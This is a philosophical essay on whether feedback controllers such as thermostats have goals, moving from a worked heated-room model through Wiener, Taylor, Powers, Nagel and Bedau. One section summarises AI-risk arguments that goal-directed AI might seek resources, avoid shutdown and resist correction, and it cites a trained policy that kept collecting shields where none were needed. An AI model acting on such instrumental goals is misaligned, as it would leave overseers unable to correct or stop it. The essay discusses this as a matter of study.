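# Whether negative-feedback control loops count as goal-directed agents

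## How a feedback loop works and what is being asked of it

A negative-feedback control loop measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a set value, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature, a car's cruise control with speed, and the float valve in a toilet tank with water level. Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, traces the idea to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who drove a clock with a steady trickle of water by keeping the water in the supply vessel at a constant level. The principle became famous with the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in 1788. Two metal balls on a rotating shaft fly outwards as the engine speeds up, and their movement closes the steam valve.

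Devices like these reach the same result under changing conditions, and people easily slip into saying that they are trying to. In a 1943 paper, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow called such behaviour purposeful and meant it literally. Pickering treats the paper as central to the founding of cybernetics in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Other writers hold that a thermostat wants nothing, and that the purpose belongs to the people who build and use it. The disagreement now has practical importance because some arguments about the dangers of AI rest on the premise that advanced systems will pursue goals. If a thermostat already has a goal in the sense those arguments need, then very simple devices can have such goals, and the goals are mostly harmless. If it does not, someone has to explain what more a system needs in order to have one.

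### One heated room

Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the occupant of a room with an electric heater wants it to be 20 °C inside. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the loop measures and holds. A sensor on the wall measures it. The occupant turns a dial to 20, which is the set point. A controller subtracts the sensor's reading from the set point to get the error, then converts the error into a command to the heater. The heater is the actuator, the part that can change the controlled variable. A disturbance is any outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the set point, such as a cold front or an open window.

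A single equation describes the room, with time in hours and temperature in degrees Celsius:

dT/dt = −(T − Tout)/5 + 6u

The left side is the rate at which the room temperature T changes. The first term on the right is the heat that leaks out: a room 15 degrees warmer than the street cools at a fifth of that, 3 degrees an hour. The second term is the heater. Its setting u runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full power), and full power would warm a perfectly insulated room by 6 degrees an hour. The controller follows an equally short rule:

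u = 0.5(20 − T), but never below 0 or above 1

Engineers call this proportional control because doubling the error doubles the heat. The heater runs at half power when the temperature is one degree below the set point, and at full power when it is two or more degrees below.

Suppose the room starts at the outdoor temperature. The error is 15 degrees, so the heater runs at full power, and the room reaches 18 °C after a little under three hours. From there the heater's output falls as the error shrinks. The room stops warming when the heater supplies heat as fast as it leaks out, that is, when (T − 5)/5 = 3(20 − T). This happens at 19.06 °C, with the heater at 47% of full power.

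The room never gets to 20 because at 20 the error would be zero, the heater would be off, and the room would start to cool. Some error has to remain to keep the heater running. Watt's governor had the same shortfall, so an engine under load ran slightly slower than before. As FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook chapter, notes, a proportional term alone does not force the error to zero, and engineers usually add integral control, a second term that builds up for as long as any error lasts. The occupant could also turn the dial to 21, which gives exactly 20 on a 5-degree day and slightly less on a colder one. An observer who had to guess from the thermometer alone what the loop was "aiming at" would be off by about a degree.

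Now the temperature outside falls ten degrees to −5 °C. As the room cools, the error grows, the heater rises to 78%, and the room settles at 18.44 °C. If the heater had stayed at 47%, the room would have fallen to 9.06 °C. The drop outside therefore cools the room by 0.625 degrees with feedback and by the full 10 degrees, sixteen times as much, without it.

The sixteen comes from the loop gain, the strength of the correction for each unit of error. One degree of error adds half of full power, which is enough to hold the room 15 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be, so the loop gain is 15. Of every 16 degrees the weather would take from the room, the heater makes up 15 and one remains as error. In general, feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by one plus the loop gain. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, work through a cruise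 control with a loop gain of 100. A 1% slope slows their car by 5 miles an hour when the throttle stays fixed, and by about a twentieth of a mile an hour, 101 times less, when the speedometer reading feeds back to the throttle.

| Outside (°C) | Heater setting with feedback | Room with feedback (°C) | Room with heater fixed at 47% (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 19.06 | 19.06 |
| −5 | 78% | 18.44 | 9.06 |
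| −12 | 100% | 18.00 | 2.06 |
| −20 | 100% | 10.00 | −5.94 |

The last two rows show where the loop stops regulating the room's temperature. At −12 °C outside, the heater reaches full power. If the outside temperature drops further, the room's temperature drops by the same amount, as it would with no controller, because the loop has no other means of correction.

The loop does not measure the weather. Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* makes the same point about cruise control, which measures only a car's speed but can hold it steady despite hills, headwinds, a trailer or a fouled spark plug. The drawback is that a loop controls its sensor's reading, which may differ from what people care about. One of the three textbook authors had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from the thermostat. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the sensor is warm and the error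 is small, even though the author is freezing in the study.

### Open loops, runaway loops and the household thermostat

A heater on a timer is the usual contrast. Someone works out that half power should hold the room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, sets the heater to half power from six in the morning, and leaves it. Engineers call this open-loop control because the room's temperature has no effect on the heater. The heated room with its sensor is a closed loop because the heater changes the temperature, which in turn changes the heater's output.

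Open-loop control can be more accurate than feedback control. When the weather and the heater both match the assumptions used to set the timer, the timer brings the room to exactly 20 °C, while the proportional controller reaches only 19.06 °C. But when it is −5 °C outside, the same half power leaves the room at 10 °C.

The corrections must also have the right sign. In negative feedback, a rise in the controlled variable triggers an action that lowers it. In positive feedback, a rise leads to a further rise, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound system howls. If the heater's output rose with every degree above 20 °C instead of every degree below, the room on a 5 °C day would end up at either 5 °C or 35 °C, depending on where it started. The loop would still sense the temperature and act on it, but it would not hold the room near 20 °C.

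Even with the right sign, feedback can fail if it is too strong for the delays in the system, because each correction arrives late and overshoots. The astronomer George Airy saw this in the nineteenth century with a governor for turning telescopes against the Earth's rotation, and reported that the machine "became perfectly wild". The room equation leaves out such delays, which in a real room limit how far an engineer can raise the loop gain.

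Most household thermostats are simpler than the proportional controller. They switch the heating fully on when the room is a little below the set point and fully off when it is a little above. In the room described here, with switching points at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the heater would alternate between 20 minutes on and 20 minutes off when it is 5 °C outside, and between an hour on and 12 minutes off when it is −5 °C. The room temperature never settles, but it stays within the same one-degree band at both outdoor temperatures.

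### Two questions

One can ask whether this arrangement has a goal in any sense, and whether it has one in the sense used in arguments about dangerous AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of those arguments, describes the central worry that some advanced systems may function as agents pursuing goals and, as a result, acquire resources, avoid shutdown and resist correction. They would do so because resources and continued operation help with many different goals. Goals pursued because they help achieve other goals are called instrumental goals.

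The answers could differ because "goal" may mean only an outcome that a system keeps correcting towards, and the heated room has such an outcome. The risk arguments depend on a system that finds and uses new ways to reach its outcome, but a device can correct reliably with one built-in method and never find another.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses this point to challenge the arguments for AI risk. Some steps in those arguments are reasons to expect goal-directed AI, such as its commercial usefulness. Others are claims that goal-directed AI would try to control everything. Grace doubts that "goal-directed" means the same thing in both places, and imagines a spectrum of systems. It begins with a thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and then one that also controls the windows. It ends with a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit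 (the 20 °C of the room above) by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. The set point stays the same along the spectrum, but the range of things the system will do to maintain it changes. Grace allows that this may not be a single scale.

A "yes" to the broad question therefore does not imply a "yes" to the narrow one. Arguing for "no" on the grounds that thermostats have no desires also helps little, unless one can show that the risk arguments depend on desires. Bales and colleagues state that the case for AI seeking and gaining power does not assume that AI systems will be conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires.

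### Four test cases

Definitions of a goal are easier to compare when each is applied to the same four examples.

A marble pushed up any side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, though it has no sensor, set point or controller. Similarly, a warmed room with its heater off drifts back to the temperature of the street. Few people would say that the marble has a goal, so a definition of goal-directedness that includes it is probably too loose. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the general theory of agency, raises this objection to accounts based on persistence and return to a preferred state, because a flame and a hurricane also show stable or recurrent behaviour.

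Informed people disagree about whether a thermostat, meaning the heated room with its fixed rule, is an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) says it is not, because the thermostat has no model of how its actions lead to outcomes and cannot adapt if that relation changes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answer depends on a prior and arbitrary choice about what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, since one could describe even a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.

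Unlike the thermostat, a self-adjusting controller changes its own rule. Suppose the heater ages and loses half its power. With the factor fixed at 0.5, the room now settles at 18.24 °C on a 5-degree day. A self-adjusting controller would detect from its own record that each unit of heating command warms the room half as much as before, double the factor to 1, and bring the room back to 19.06 °C. Miehling and colleagues give the similar example of a robotic gripper that changes how it grasps when one of its fingers responds less well. Household thermostats that learn when people are at home have a different ability, since they adjust the set point to suit and can leave the rule for correcting errors unchanged.

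The last case is a trained AI policy. A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. The heater's policy is the one line given above, with the set point written into it. In reinforcement learning, the policy comes from training rather than being written by hand. The system repeatedly attempts a task and receives a reward signal, and the training process modifies it to do better. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained in this way to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it, and kept picking them up in places with no monsters, where doing so wasted effort. Training may have given it the goal of having shields, or only a habit of picking them up. Its behaviour in those two settings fits either description, and it has no dial showing a goal, as the heater's dial shows its set point.

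## The 1943 claim that feedback is purpose

The idea that feedback amounts to purpose came out of a gunnery problem. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. As Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Wiener then worked on an "anti-aircraft predictor", a device to calculate where an enemy plane would be a few moments later. Wiener (1961) explained in *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, that a bomber flew at an appreciable fraction of the shell's speed, so the gunner had to aim at where the two would meet. The simplest method was to extend the plane's course in a straight line, but a pilot under fire zigzags. Wiener thought the zigzags might be partly predictable, because too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious or break up the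 plane, and frightened people tend to fall back on their training.

The predictor was not a success, according to Pickering, but it led Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to consider how people control their movements. A gunner was usually part of the aiming system and a pilot steered the target, so the equations had to describe both. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback. Someone who decides to pick up a pencil does not choose which muscles to contract, and few people could name them. Once the person decides, the movement proceeds so that the gap between hand and pencil keeps shrinking, which requires the nervous system to receive information about that gap.

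### Four divisions of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed a general classification of behaviour. They study an object only through its input (outside events that alter it) and its output (changes it produces in its surroundings), and deliberately leave out its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Because that includes almost everything, they divide behaviour into classes.

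"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object is the source of the energy in its output, and passive if that energy comes directly from the input or stays outside the object throughout. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

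Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify the action while it is under way. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" restricts this to negative feedback and calls such behaviour teleological, an old philosophical word for whatever is explained by its end. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object responds to where its goal will be. The order of prediction rises with the number of paths the object has to foresee.

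| Example | Where Rosenblueth and colleagues place it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown object | Passive | All its energy comes from the throw |
| Soaring bird | Passive | The energy it uses stays in the air around it |
| Roulette wheel | Not purposeful | Its makers designed it to favour no result |
| Clock | Not purposeful | It runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition |
| Gun | Not purposeful | People can aim it, but it fires just as well at random |
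| Snake striking a frog | Purposeful, no feedback | The strike is over before the eye could correct it |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Purposeful, with feedback | Signals from the target steer it |
| Amoeba | Feedback, not predictive | It follows a source and shows no sign of anticipating it |
| Bloodhound on a trail | Feedback, not predictive | Smell gives it distance but no path through time |
| Cat chasing a mouse | First-order prediction | It runs to where the mouse will be |
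| Person throwing a stone at a moving target | Second-order prediction | The thrower must foresee the paths of target and stone |

Shooting with a bow or a sling requires a still higher order of prediction. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach.

The paper never mentions a thermostat, but under its scheme the heated room's behaviour is purposeful, feedback-controlled and non-predictive, because the heater supplies the energy, the error controls the heater, and the controller responds only to the present temperature. The self-adjusting controller is in the same class, because the scheme has no division for systems that change their own rule.

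The energy test excludes the marble in the bowl, whose motion comes from the push that raised it, and most people would welcome that. But it also seems to exclude the float valve in a toilet tank, a plain case of negative feedback, because the energy that lifts the float and shuts the valve comes directly from the input, the rising water. The valve would pass the test if the water main counted as part of the object, but then the result would depend on where the observer draws the boundary. Whether a device supplies its own energy seems to be a separate question from whether it has a goal.

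### "May be interpreted" and "intrinsically purposeful"

Rosenblueth and colleagues claim less than their vocabulary suggests. They reject the view that all machines are purposeful, which is why the table includes the clock and the gun, and they do not credit the torpedo with feelings. They also drop the notion of a final cause, a future state that produces present events. They think teleology fell into disrepute because people had defined it that way, and that the useful idea of purpose was discarded with it. They restrict "teleological" to behaviour controlled by the difference between an object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". A fully deterministic machine can behave like that. They accept that animals and machines are built differently, since organisms are mostly colloids and proteins while machines are mostly metal, and they write that "the ultimate model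 of a cat is of course another cat". But they assert that one classification of behaviour works for both, and that no difference in kind has turned up so far.

The definition counts behaviour as purposeful if someone may interpret it as aimed at a goal, which seems to leave the matter to the observer. Yet the paper calls some machines "intrinsically purposeful", with the torpedo as its example, and maintains that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact rather than an arbitrary interpretation. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that their definition is vague and even "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because they find it useful.

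The two statements can be reconciled. Perhaps an observer is justified in interpreting the torpedo as pursuing the ship because the torpedo's distance off target does in fact control its rudder. The interpretation would then be right or wrong, and an observer could check it from outside, as the behaviourist method requires, by moving the ship and watching whether the torpedo turns.

But this reading does not cover everything the paper calls purposeful. One of its examples of purpose without feedback is a machine set to strike a luminous object, although the machine is insensitive to light. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal "at some time". The snake meets that condition because it sees the frog before it strikes. The blind machine never receives any signal from the light, which only the person who aimed it saw. An aimed gun is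 the same in that respect, yet the paper does not count the gun as purposeful. Intrinsic purpose makes sense for the torpedo and probably for the snake, but the blind machine is purposeful only in the looser, observer's sense.

### The trembling hand

The paper also makes an empirical argument, which came from considering how feedback systems fail. Wiener and Bigelow knew that a ship's steering engine, like Airy's telescope governor, can oscillate uncontrollably when its feedback is too strong. If voluntary movement depends on feedback, some people should have the same fault. So they asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disease in which a patient trying to pick up a pencil overshoots and starts to oscillate in this way. He answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

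Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with cerebellar disease who looks normal at rest. When the patient is asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The engineering explanation is that corrections arrive late. Suppose the hand swings from side to side once a second and each correction is delayed by half a second. A command to move left, issued when the hand is too far right, takes effect when the hand is already too far left and pushes it further left, so negative feedback becomes positive at that frequency. Rosenblueth and colleagues propose that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms behind purposeful movement.

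Too little feedback should also cause trouble, and Wiener found an example in tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that destroys the sense of where one's limbs are. Patients who cannot compensate by sight are unable to pick up a pencil.

This is respectable evidence about movement. The theorists had predicted the symptom before they knew of a disease that showed it, although doctors already knew the disease well, and a match between two oscillations does not demonstrate a shared mechanism. It is weaker evidence that purpose *is* negative feedback. The patient with the trembling hand still means to drink. The paper describes the spilled water as a purpose unfulfilled, which makes sense only if the purpose remains when the loop fails. A defender could say that the slower part of the movement, which carries the glass towards the mouth, still runs on negative feedback. Even so, drinking seems to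 be the patient's purpose because that is what the patient set out to do, regardless of how well the movement is corrected.

### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) examines the 1943 definitions one at a time, starting with behaviour. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object behaves whenever things move around it. This objection does little damage alone, since the 1943 paper concedes that the term is too broad without further divisions. But it does mean that the definition of "purposeful" has to separate purposeful behaviour from every other such change.

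Taylor then turned to the definition of a goal, which requires a "definite correlation" with another object or event. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word "correlation" once and never defines it, so Taylor took it in its ordinary sense of some mutual relation. But every process that ends leaves its object in some relation to something. A car that runs out of petrol outside a church has reached a definite position relative to the church, and the definition lets an observer call that the car's goal. Nobody does, and Taylor suspected that this is because observers tacitly bring in human purposes, since they know what people want cars for.

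Feedback might seem to repair this, since the church had no part in steering the car. Taylor's counterexample was a torpedo that a ship pulls in by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. It ends up at the ship, and the rope brings it back into line whenever something deflects it. If reaching the target and correcting for disturbances are enough, the towed torpedo is as purposeful as the target-seeking one. Taylor concluded that the cyberneticians' "teleology" had only a superficial likeness to what philosophers had meant by the word. (Critics also raised cases in which the thing sought does not exist, or in which one movement would serve several goals.)

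The 1943 scheme classes the towed torpedo as passive because the ship supplies the energy, and so excludes it at the first division. But the float valve shows that this test is unreliable. I think the right distinction is that the target-seeking torpedo measures an error and uses the measurement to direct a separate source of power, while the rope simply pulls. However, this depends on how the two devices work inside, which the behaviourist method was supposed to ignore.

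### The reply and the rejoinder

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered in the same year. They dismissed some of the objections as merely verbal and accused Taylor of relying on an outdated, Newtonian picture of physics. Their main argument was an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, in which a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked whether the analysis of the car's behaviour would change in any important way if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver. In both cases the man dodges and the car swerves after him, so an onlooker who calls the first car's behaviour purposeful because of what it does must, to be consistent, say the same of the second. They also wrote that whether machines "are or can be like men" was "irrelevant" to science. The historian Peter Galison discusses this passage, and a reader's notes on the annotation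 site Hypothesis (2022) reproduce it.

The example is less neutral than it looks, because its wording includes a clear purpose before it is established who or what is driving. It also relies on the assumption that behaviour is the only basis for attributing purpose. Taylor pointed out in a rejoinder that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do, so a human driver would already know the purpose.

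Their other example is stronger because it shows that a weapon may pursue something its designer never meant it to pursue. Suppose a gun built to track enemy aircraft locks on to a passing car. Anyone who attributes all the purpose to the designer cannot use that purpose to predict where the gun will point next, because the designer meant it to hit planes. A broken clock also fails to do what its designer wanted, but it does not correct for interference, whereas the gun turns when the car turns. Wiener later based a warning about machines on this kind of divergence.

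Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose to replace theirs, and he supplied one in his rejoinder. On his account, an agent behaves purposefully if it desires something and acts in a way that it believes will bring that about. Taylor allowed the belief and the desire to be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also noted that the cyberneticians' thesis was not new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a nearly identical one in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples, and in 1914 Stevenson Smith had described many such devices as cases of self-adjustment without mentioning purpose.

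If a belief can be as minimal as the sitter's belief about the chair, it is not obvious why a thermostat cannot have one, so Taylor needs another reason to exclude machines. The philosopher Hans Jonas later offered such a reason, arguing that a feedback machine serves a purpose but does not have a purpose itself.

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the critics mainly attacked the black-box method and the word "teleological", and that both camps accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. That seems a fair account of where the exchange ended. Taylor had shown that the 1943 definition of a goal, as written, covers far too much. But Rosenblueth and Wiener had a real class of systems in mind, which includes animals and machines and requires no causes from the future. Neither side had an argument to settle whether systems in that class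 should be called purposeful.

### Powers and the reference signal

William Powers, an American physicist and engineer who brought control theory into psychology, gave the cybernetic position its most careful later defence. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that the cyberneticians had misidentified what the loop controls. Engineers speak of controlling a machine's output because they care about what it does to the world. But the loop holds its *input*, the signal from its sensor, steady by varying its output as much as necessary. In living things this signal is a perception, so the approach is called perceptual control theory.

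A linear loop is enough to show the point. Let p be the sensed quantity, r the reference signal (the set point), d the disturbance, o the effect of the system's action and G the loop gain:

o = G(r − p)  and  p = o + d

Solving the two equations together gives

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)  and  o = G(r − d)/(1 + G)

When the loop gain G is large, the perception p stays close to the reference r. The action o comes close to r − d, so it offsets changes in the disturbance d. The heated room, with its loop gain of 15, behaved this way when it got colder outside.

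Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, concludes from this pattern that a psychologist who studied a thermostat as a stimulus-response device would see a nearly constant room temperature and a wildly varying heating bill, and that no function could relate the two. The last claim is too strong, because the heated room's proportional rule is such a function, and a precise enough thermometer would reveal it. But the rule contains the set point, and a psychologist who left the set point out would not understand why the heater does what it does.

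Powers wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose". Psychologists had missed this partly because a diagram in Wiener's book labelled the reference "input", which readers took to mean a sensory stimulus. Powers illustrates the point with a common laboratory task in which a person uses a control to keep a cursor on a mark. The experimenter treats any distance between cursor and mark as the person's error. But the person could as easily hold the cursor an inch to the left, as a pilot can hold a plane's nose below level to lose height. The experimenter would then record a persistent error although the person was making none, and could correct it only by persuading the person to choose a different reference.

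This largely answers Taylor's complaint about goals, because it defines the goal as the value that the system maintains against disturbances, rather than whatever state a process happens to end in. An observer can look for that value by disturbing one quantity after another and seeing which the system restores. The car outside the church maintains no such value. The account also covers the trembling hand, since a reference can stay fixed while the loop that should reach it oscillates.

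Followers of Powers still distinguish the thermostat from the person. Yin calls the thermostat "a teleological machine" but adds that its user sets its reference, whereas an organism's reference signals are its own. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* uses driving to make the same contrast. Cruise control has buttons that change its target speed, but a human driver has no such buttons and, when asked to slow down, may speed up just to annoy the passenger.

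The origin of a loop's reference may separate simple systems from elaborate ones without separating systems that have purposes from systems that do not. In Powers's theory, control loops form a hierarchy within the organism, and many loops inside a person therefore also receive their references from outside, from other loops. Those references count as the person's own because the boundary is drawn around the whole person. If the boundary is drawn around a thermostat and the program that lowers its set point at night, that system sets its own reference too.

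Nobody wrote a reference value into the trained policy that kept picking up shields, and it may contain no part that compares a perception with such a value. An observer could still disturb its surroundings to see what it acts to maintain, but that would describe only its behaviour, not show whether anything inside it corresponds to the thermostat's setting.

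## Reaching the same end by many routes, and the marble in the bowl

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers based a theory of goals on this kind of test, in which an observer disturbs a system's surroundings and watches what the system restores. The biologist E. S. Russell had written in 1945 that goal-directed behaviour involves "the use of alternative means towards the same end". Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel wanted to state this idea precisely without words such as "means" and "end". *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) lists all three among the writers who tried to replace the language of purpose with ordinary causal terms.

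Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the two central definitions. A system shows plasticity with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It shows persistence if it makes compensating changes whenever a disturbance, within some range, would otherwise prevent the outcome. On the resulting theory, which Nagel called the system-property theory, a system is goal-directed if and only if it shows both with respect to some outcome. A system's goal then depends on how it is organised now, so a thermostat that came together by accident would have the same goal as one made in a factory.

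Nagel also gave a more formal version, which Tugby reconstructs in *Teleology*. Suppose a system is in state G, and a change in one of its parts or its surroundings would take it out of G if everything else stayed the same. Nagel calls this change a primary variation. The system is "directively organised" towards G if its other parts then change so that it is back in G, or heading there, a little later.

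Suppose G is a room temperature between 18 and 20 °C. When the outdoor temperature drops from 5 to −5 °C, the loop raises the heater's output and the room stays in G. If the output stayed the same, the room would cool far below G. The loop can compensate for any outdoor temperature from −12 to 20 °C. Nagel treated the size of this range as a measure of how directively organised a system is. The self-adjusting controller ranks higher on this measure than the plain thermostat because it also compensates for a weakening heater.

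### The marble passes

The marble returns to the bottom of its bowl from any side, and a damped pendulum, which friction gradually brings to rest, settles at its lowest point again after a gust of wind. Both are plastic and persistent, so by the theory both have goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel admitted that without a further condition, the term "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and so distinguish nothing.

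Tugby wonders why the theory should not grant the marble a goal to a lesser degree than a homing missile, given that Nagel and Braithwaite already treated plasticity and persistence as matters of degree. This is consistent, but it does not help with another difficulty Bedau raises, that the theory assigns the wrong goal to a failing system. When it is −20 °C outside, the heater runs at full power and the room stays at 10 °C, although the dial is set to 20 °C. If someone warms or cools the room by a few degrees, it returns to 10 °C. The room is therefore plastic and persistent with respect to 10 °C, so the theory counts that temperature as its goal.

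Another response is that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. Bedau replies that no system would then have been goal-directed before people existed, and that undiscovered organisms would have no goals. Caring whether a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal.

### Nagel's repair and Bedau's pendulums

Nagel preferred to add Sommerhoff's condition that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that at any given moment the value of one is compatible with any value of the others. Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries the possible readings in turn and labels them S1 to S5.

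S1 requires at least two independent variables of any kind, which excludes the marble and an ideal pendulum. But a pendulum meets S1 if its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the air temperature, or if the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon, so that the pull of gravity changes slightly as the balloon rises and sinks. Nobody would think that varying a pendulum's length or altitude gives it a goal. Most real pendulums also meet S1, because factors such as air resistance affect them.

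S2 requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. Only gravity brings the rubber and balloon pendulums back to rest, so S2 excludes them. It allows one of Nagel's favourite examples, the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. When the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster, and when it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. But S2 also allows a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, which has two restoring forces but still no goal.

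S3 requires the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other. Gravity and magnetism are not coordinated, so the magnetic pendulum fails this requirement. Unfortunately, the water system fails it too, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the blood.

S4 instead requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes pendulums, because the laws of physics make the restoring force depend on the bob's displacement. It also excludes almost everything that does have a goal, because persisting toward a goal means matching the correction to the disturbance.

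Nagel answers that objection with S5, which requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent except for the balance the system itself brings about. His example is Watt's governor. Once someone disconnects it from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms, because only the linkage, not a law of nature, ties them together. Bedau replies that the same holds for the marble. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble stops returning, so its balance also depended on how the system was built.

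The table shows how each condition applies to Bedau's examples and to the heated room.

| Condition | Marble in a bowl | Rubber or balloon pendulum | Magnetic pendulum | Kidneys and muscles | Heated room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: two independent variables | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| S2: two independent restoring forces | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| S3: restoring forces independent but coordinated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
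| S4: disturbing and restoring forces independent | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| S5: independent except for the balance the system creates | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A satisfactory condition would exclude the marble and the pendulums but include the kidneys and muscles, and no condition in the table does both. The heated room fails S2 only because it has a single heater. Adding an air conditioner would supply the second restoring force that S2 requires, but it is hard to believe that this would give the room a goal.

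Bedau also considers a sixth condition, that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. His counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, while the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the band's temperature. The causal connection is complicated, but the pendulum still has no goal. Bedau concludes that the missing condition lies outside the dynamics, and proposes that the behaviour has to be of value to someone or something.

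### A connection that can be cut

Another way to exclude the marble is to require negative feedback. Tugby takes it as clear that balls in bowls are not feedback mechanisms, and suggests that feedback may be the mechanism that provides Nagel's independence. But Wimsatt complained in 1970 that the concept of feedback had passed into everyday vocabulary without getting the critical attention it deserved. The heated room shows why that matters. While the heater is neither off nor at full power, the equation for the room's temperature can take this form:

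dT/dt = −0.2(T − Tout) − 3(T − 20)

The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls and the second is the heater. They differ only in their numbers, since each pulls the temperature towards some value at a rate proportional to the distance from it. The mathematics doesn't distinguish the second term as feedback from the first as ordinary physics, and an engineer could describe an unheated room as a loop whose set point is the temperature of the street. Close to the bottom of the bowl, the force on the marble is also proportional to its displacement and points the other way. The marble therefore has negative feedback if the term only means that a change in some quantity leads to an opposing change.

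The definition used here requires a *measured* error, and Nagel's governor suggests what measuring might involve physically. Someone can cut the wire between the sensor and the heater without damaging either. The heater can then run at any setting regardless of the room's temperature, as it does on a timer. Nothing similar is possible with the marble, because slicing off the sides of the bowl removes the restoring force itself rather than leaving a force that could take any value. Bedau overlooks this difference in replying to S5.

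The same test handles two cases that caused trouble for the 1943 classification. If someone unhooks the float in a toilet tank, the valve can still be open or shut at any water level, so the float valve counts as a controller even though it seems to have no energy supply of its own. If someone cuts the rope on Taylor's towed torpedo, nothing is left to bring it to the ship, so the torpedo does not count as a controller.

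Followers of Powers distinguish organisms from the marble in the bowl by where their energy comes from. The International Association for Perceptual Control Theory (IAPCT, 2022) published the argument that a ball pushed up the side of a bowl can return using only the potential energy it gained from the push. An organism can draw on a supply that does not depend on the energy in the disturbance, so it can resist events much larger than itself. The heated room also has a supply of energy independent of the disturbance.

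But a separate energy supply is not enough. Bedau's absurd pendulum has one in its waterfall, but the current in its electromagnet does not depend on where the bob is. If a camera tracked the bob and raised the current as the bob drifted, it would be much less obvious that the pendulum has no goal. Bedau asserts in a note that versions of the theory based on internal feedback are open to the same objections, but none of his pendulums contains a sensor, so his examples do not support the claim.

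A separable sensing channel therefore looks like the best available way to distinguish the thermostat from the marble. But an observer has to look inside the system to apply this test, and the theory was supposed to work from behaviour alone. Someone could also accept the distinction and still deny that the thermostat has a goal.

### Goals that a system never reaches

The systems discussed so far have mostly reached their goals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler considered a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat is presumably after a mouse, but it catches nothing, and judging by its crouching, it could equally be waiting for a bird. Machines raise the same difficulty. A torpedo whose steering overcorrects might miss every ship it is fired at, but it would still differ from a torpedo that was not aiming at anything.

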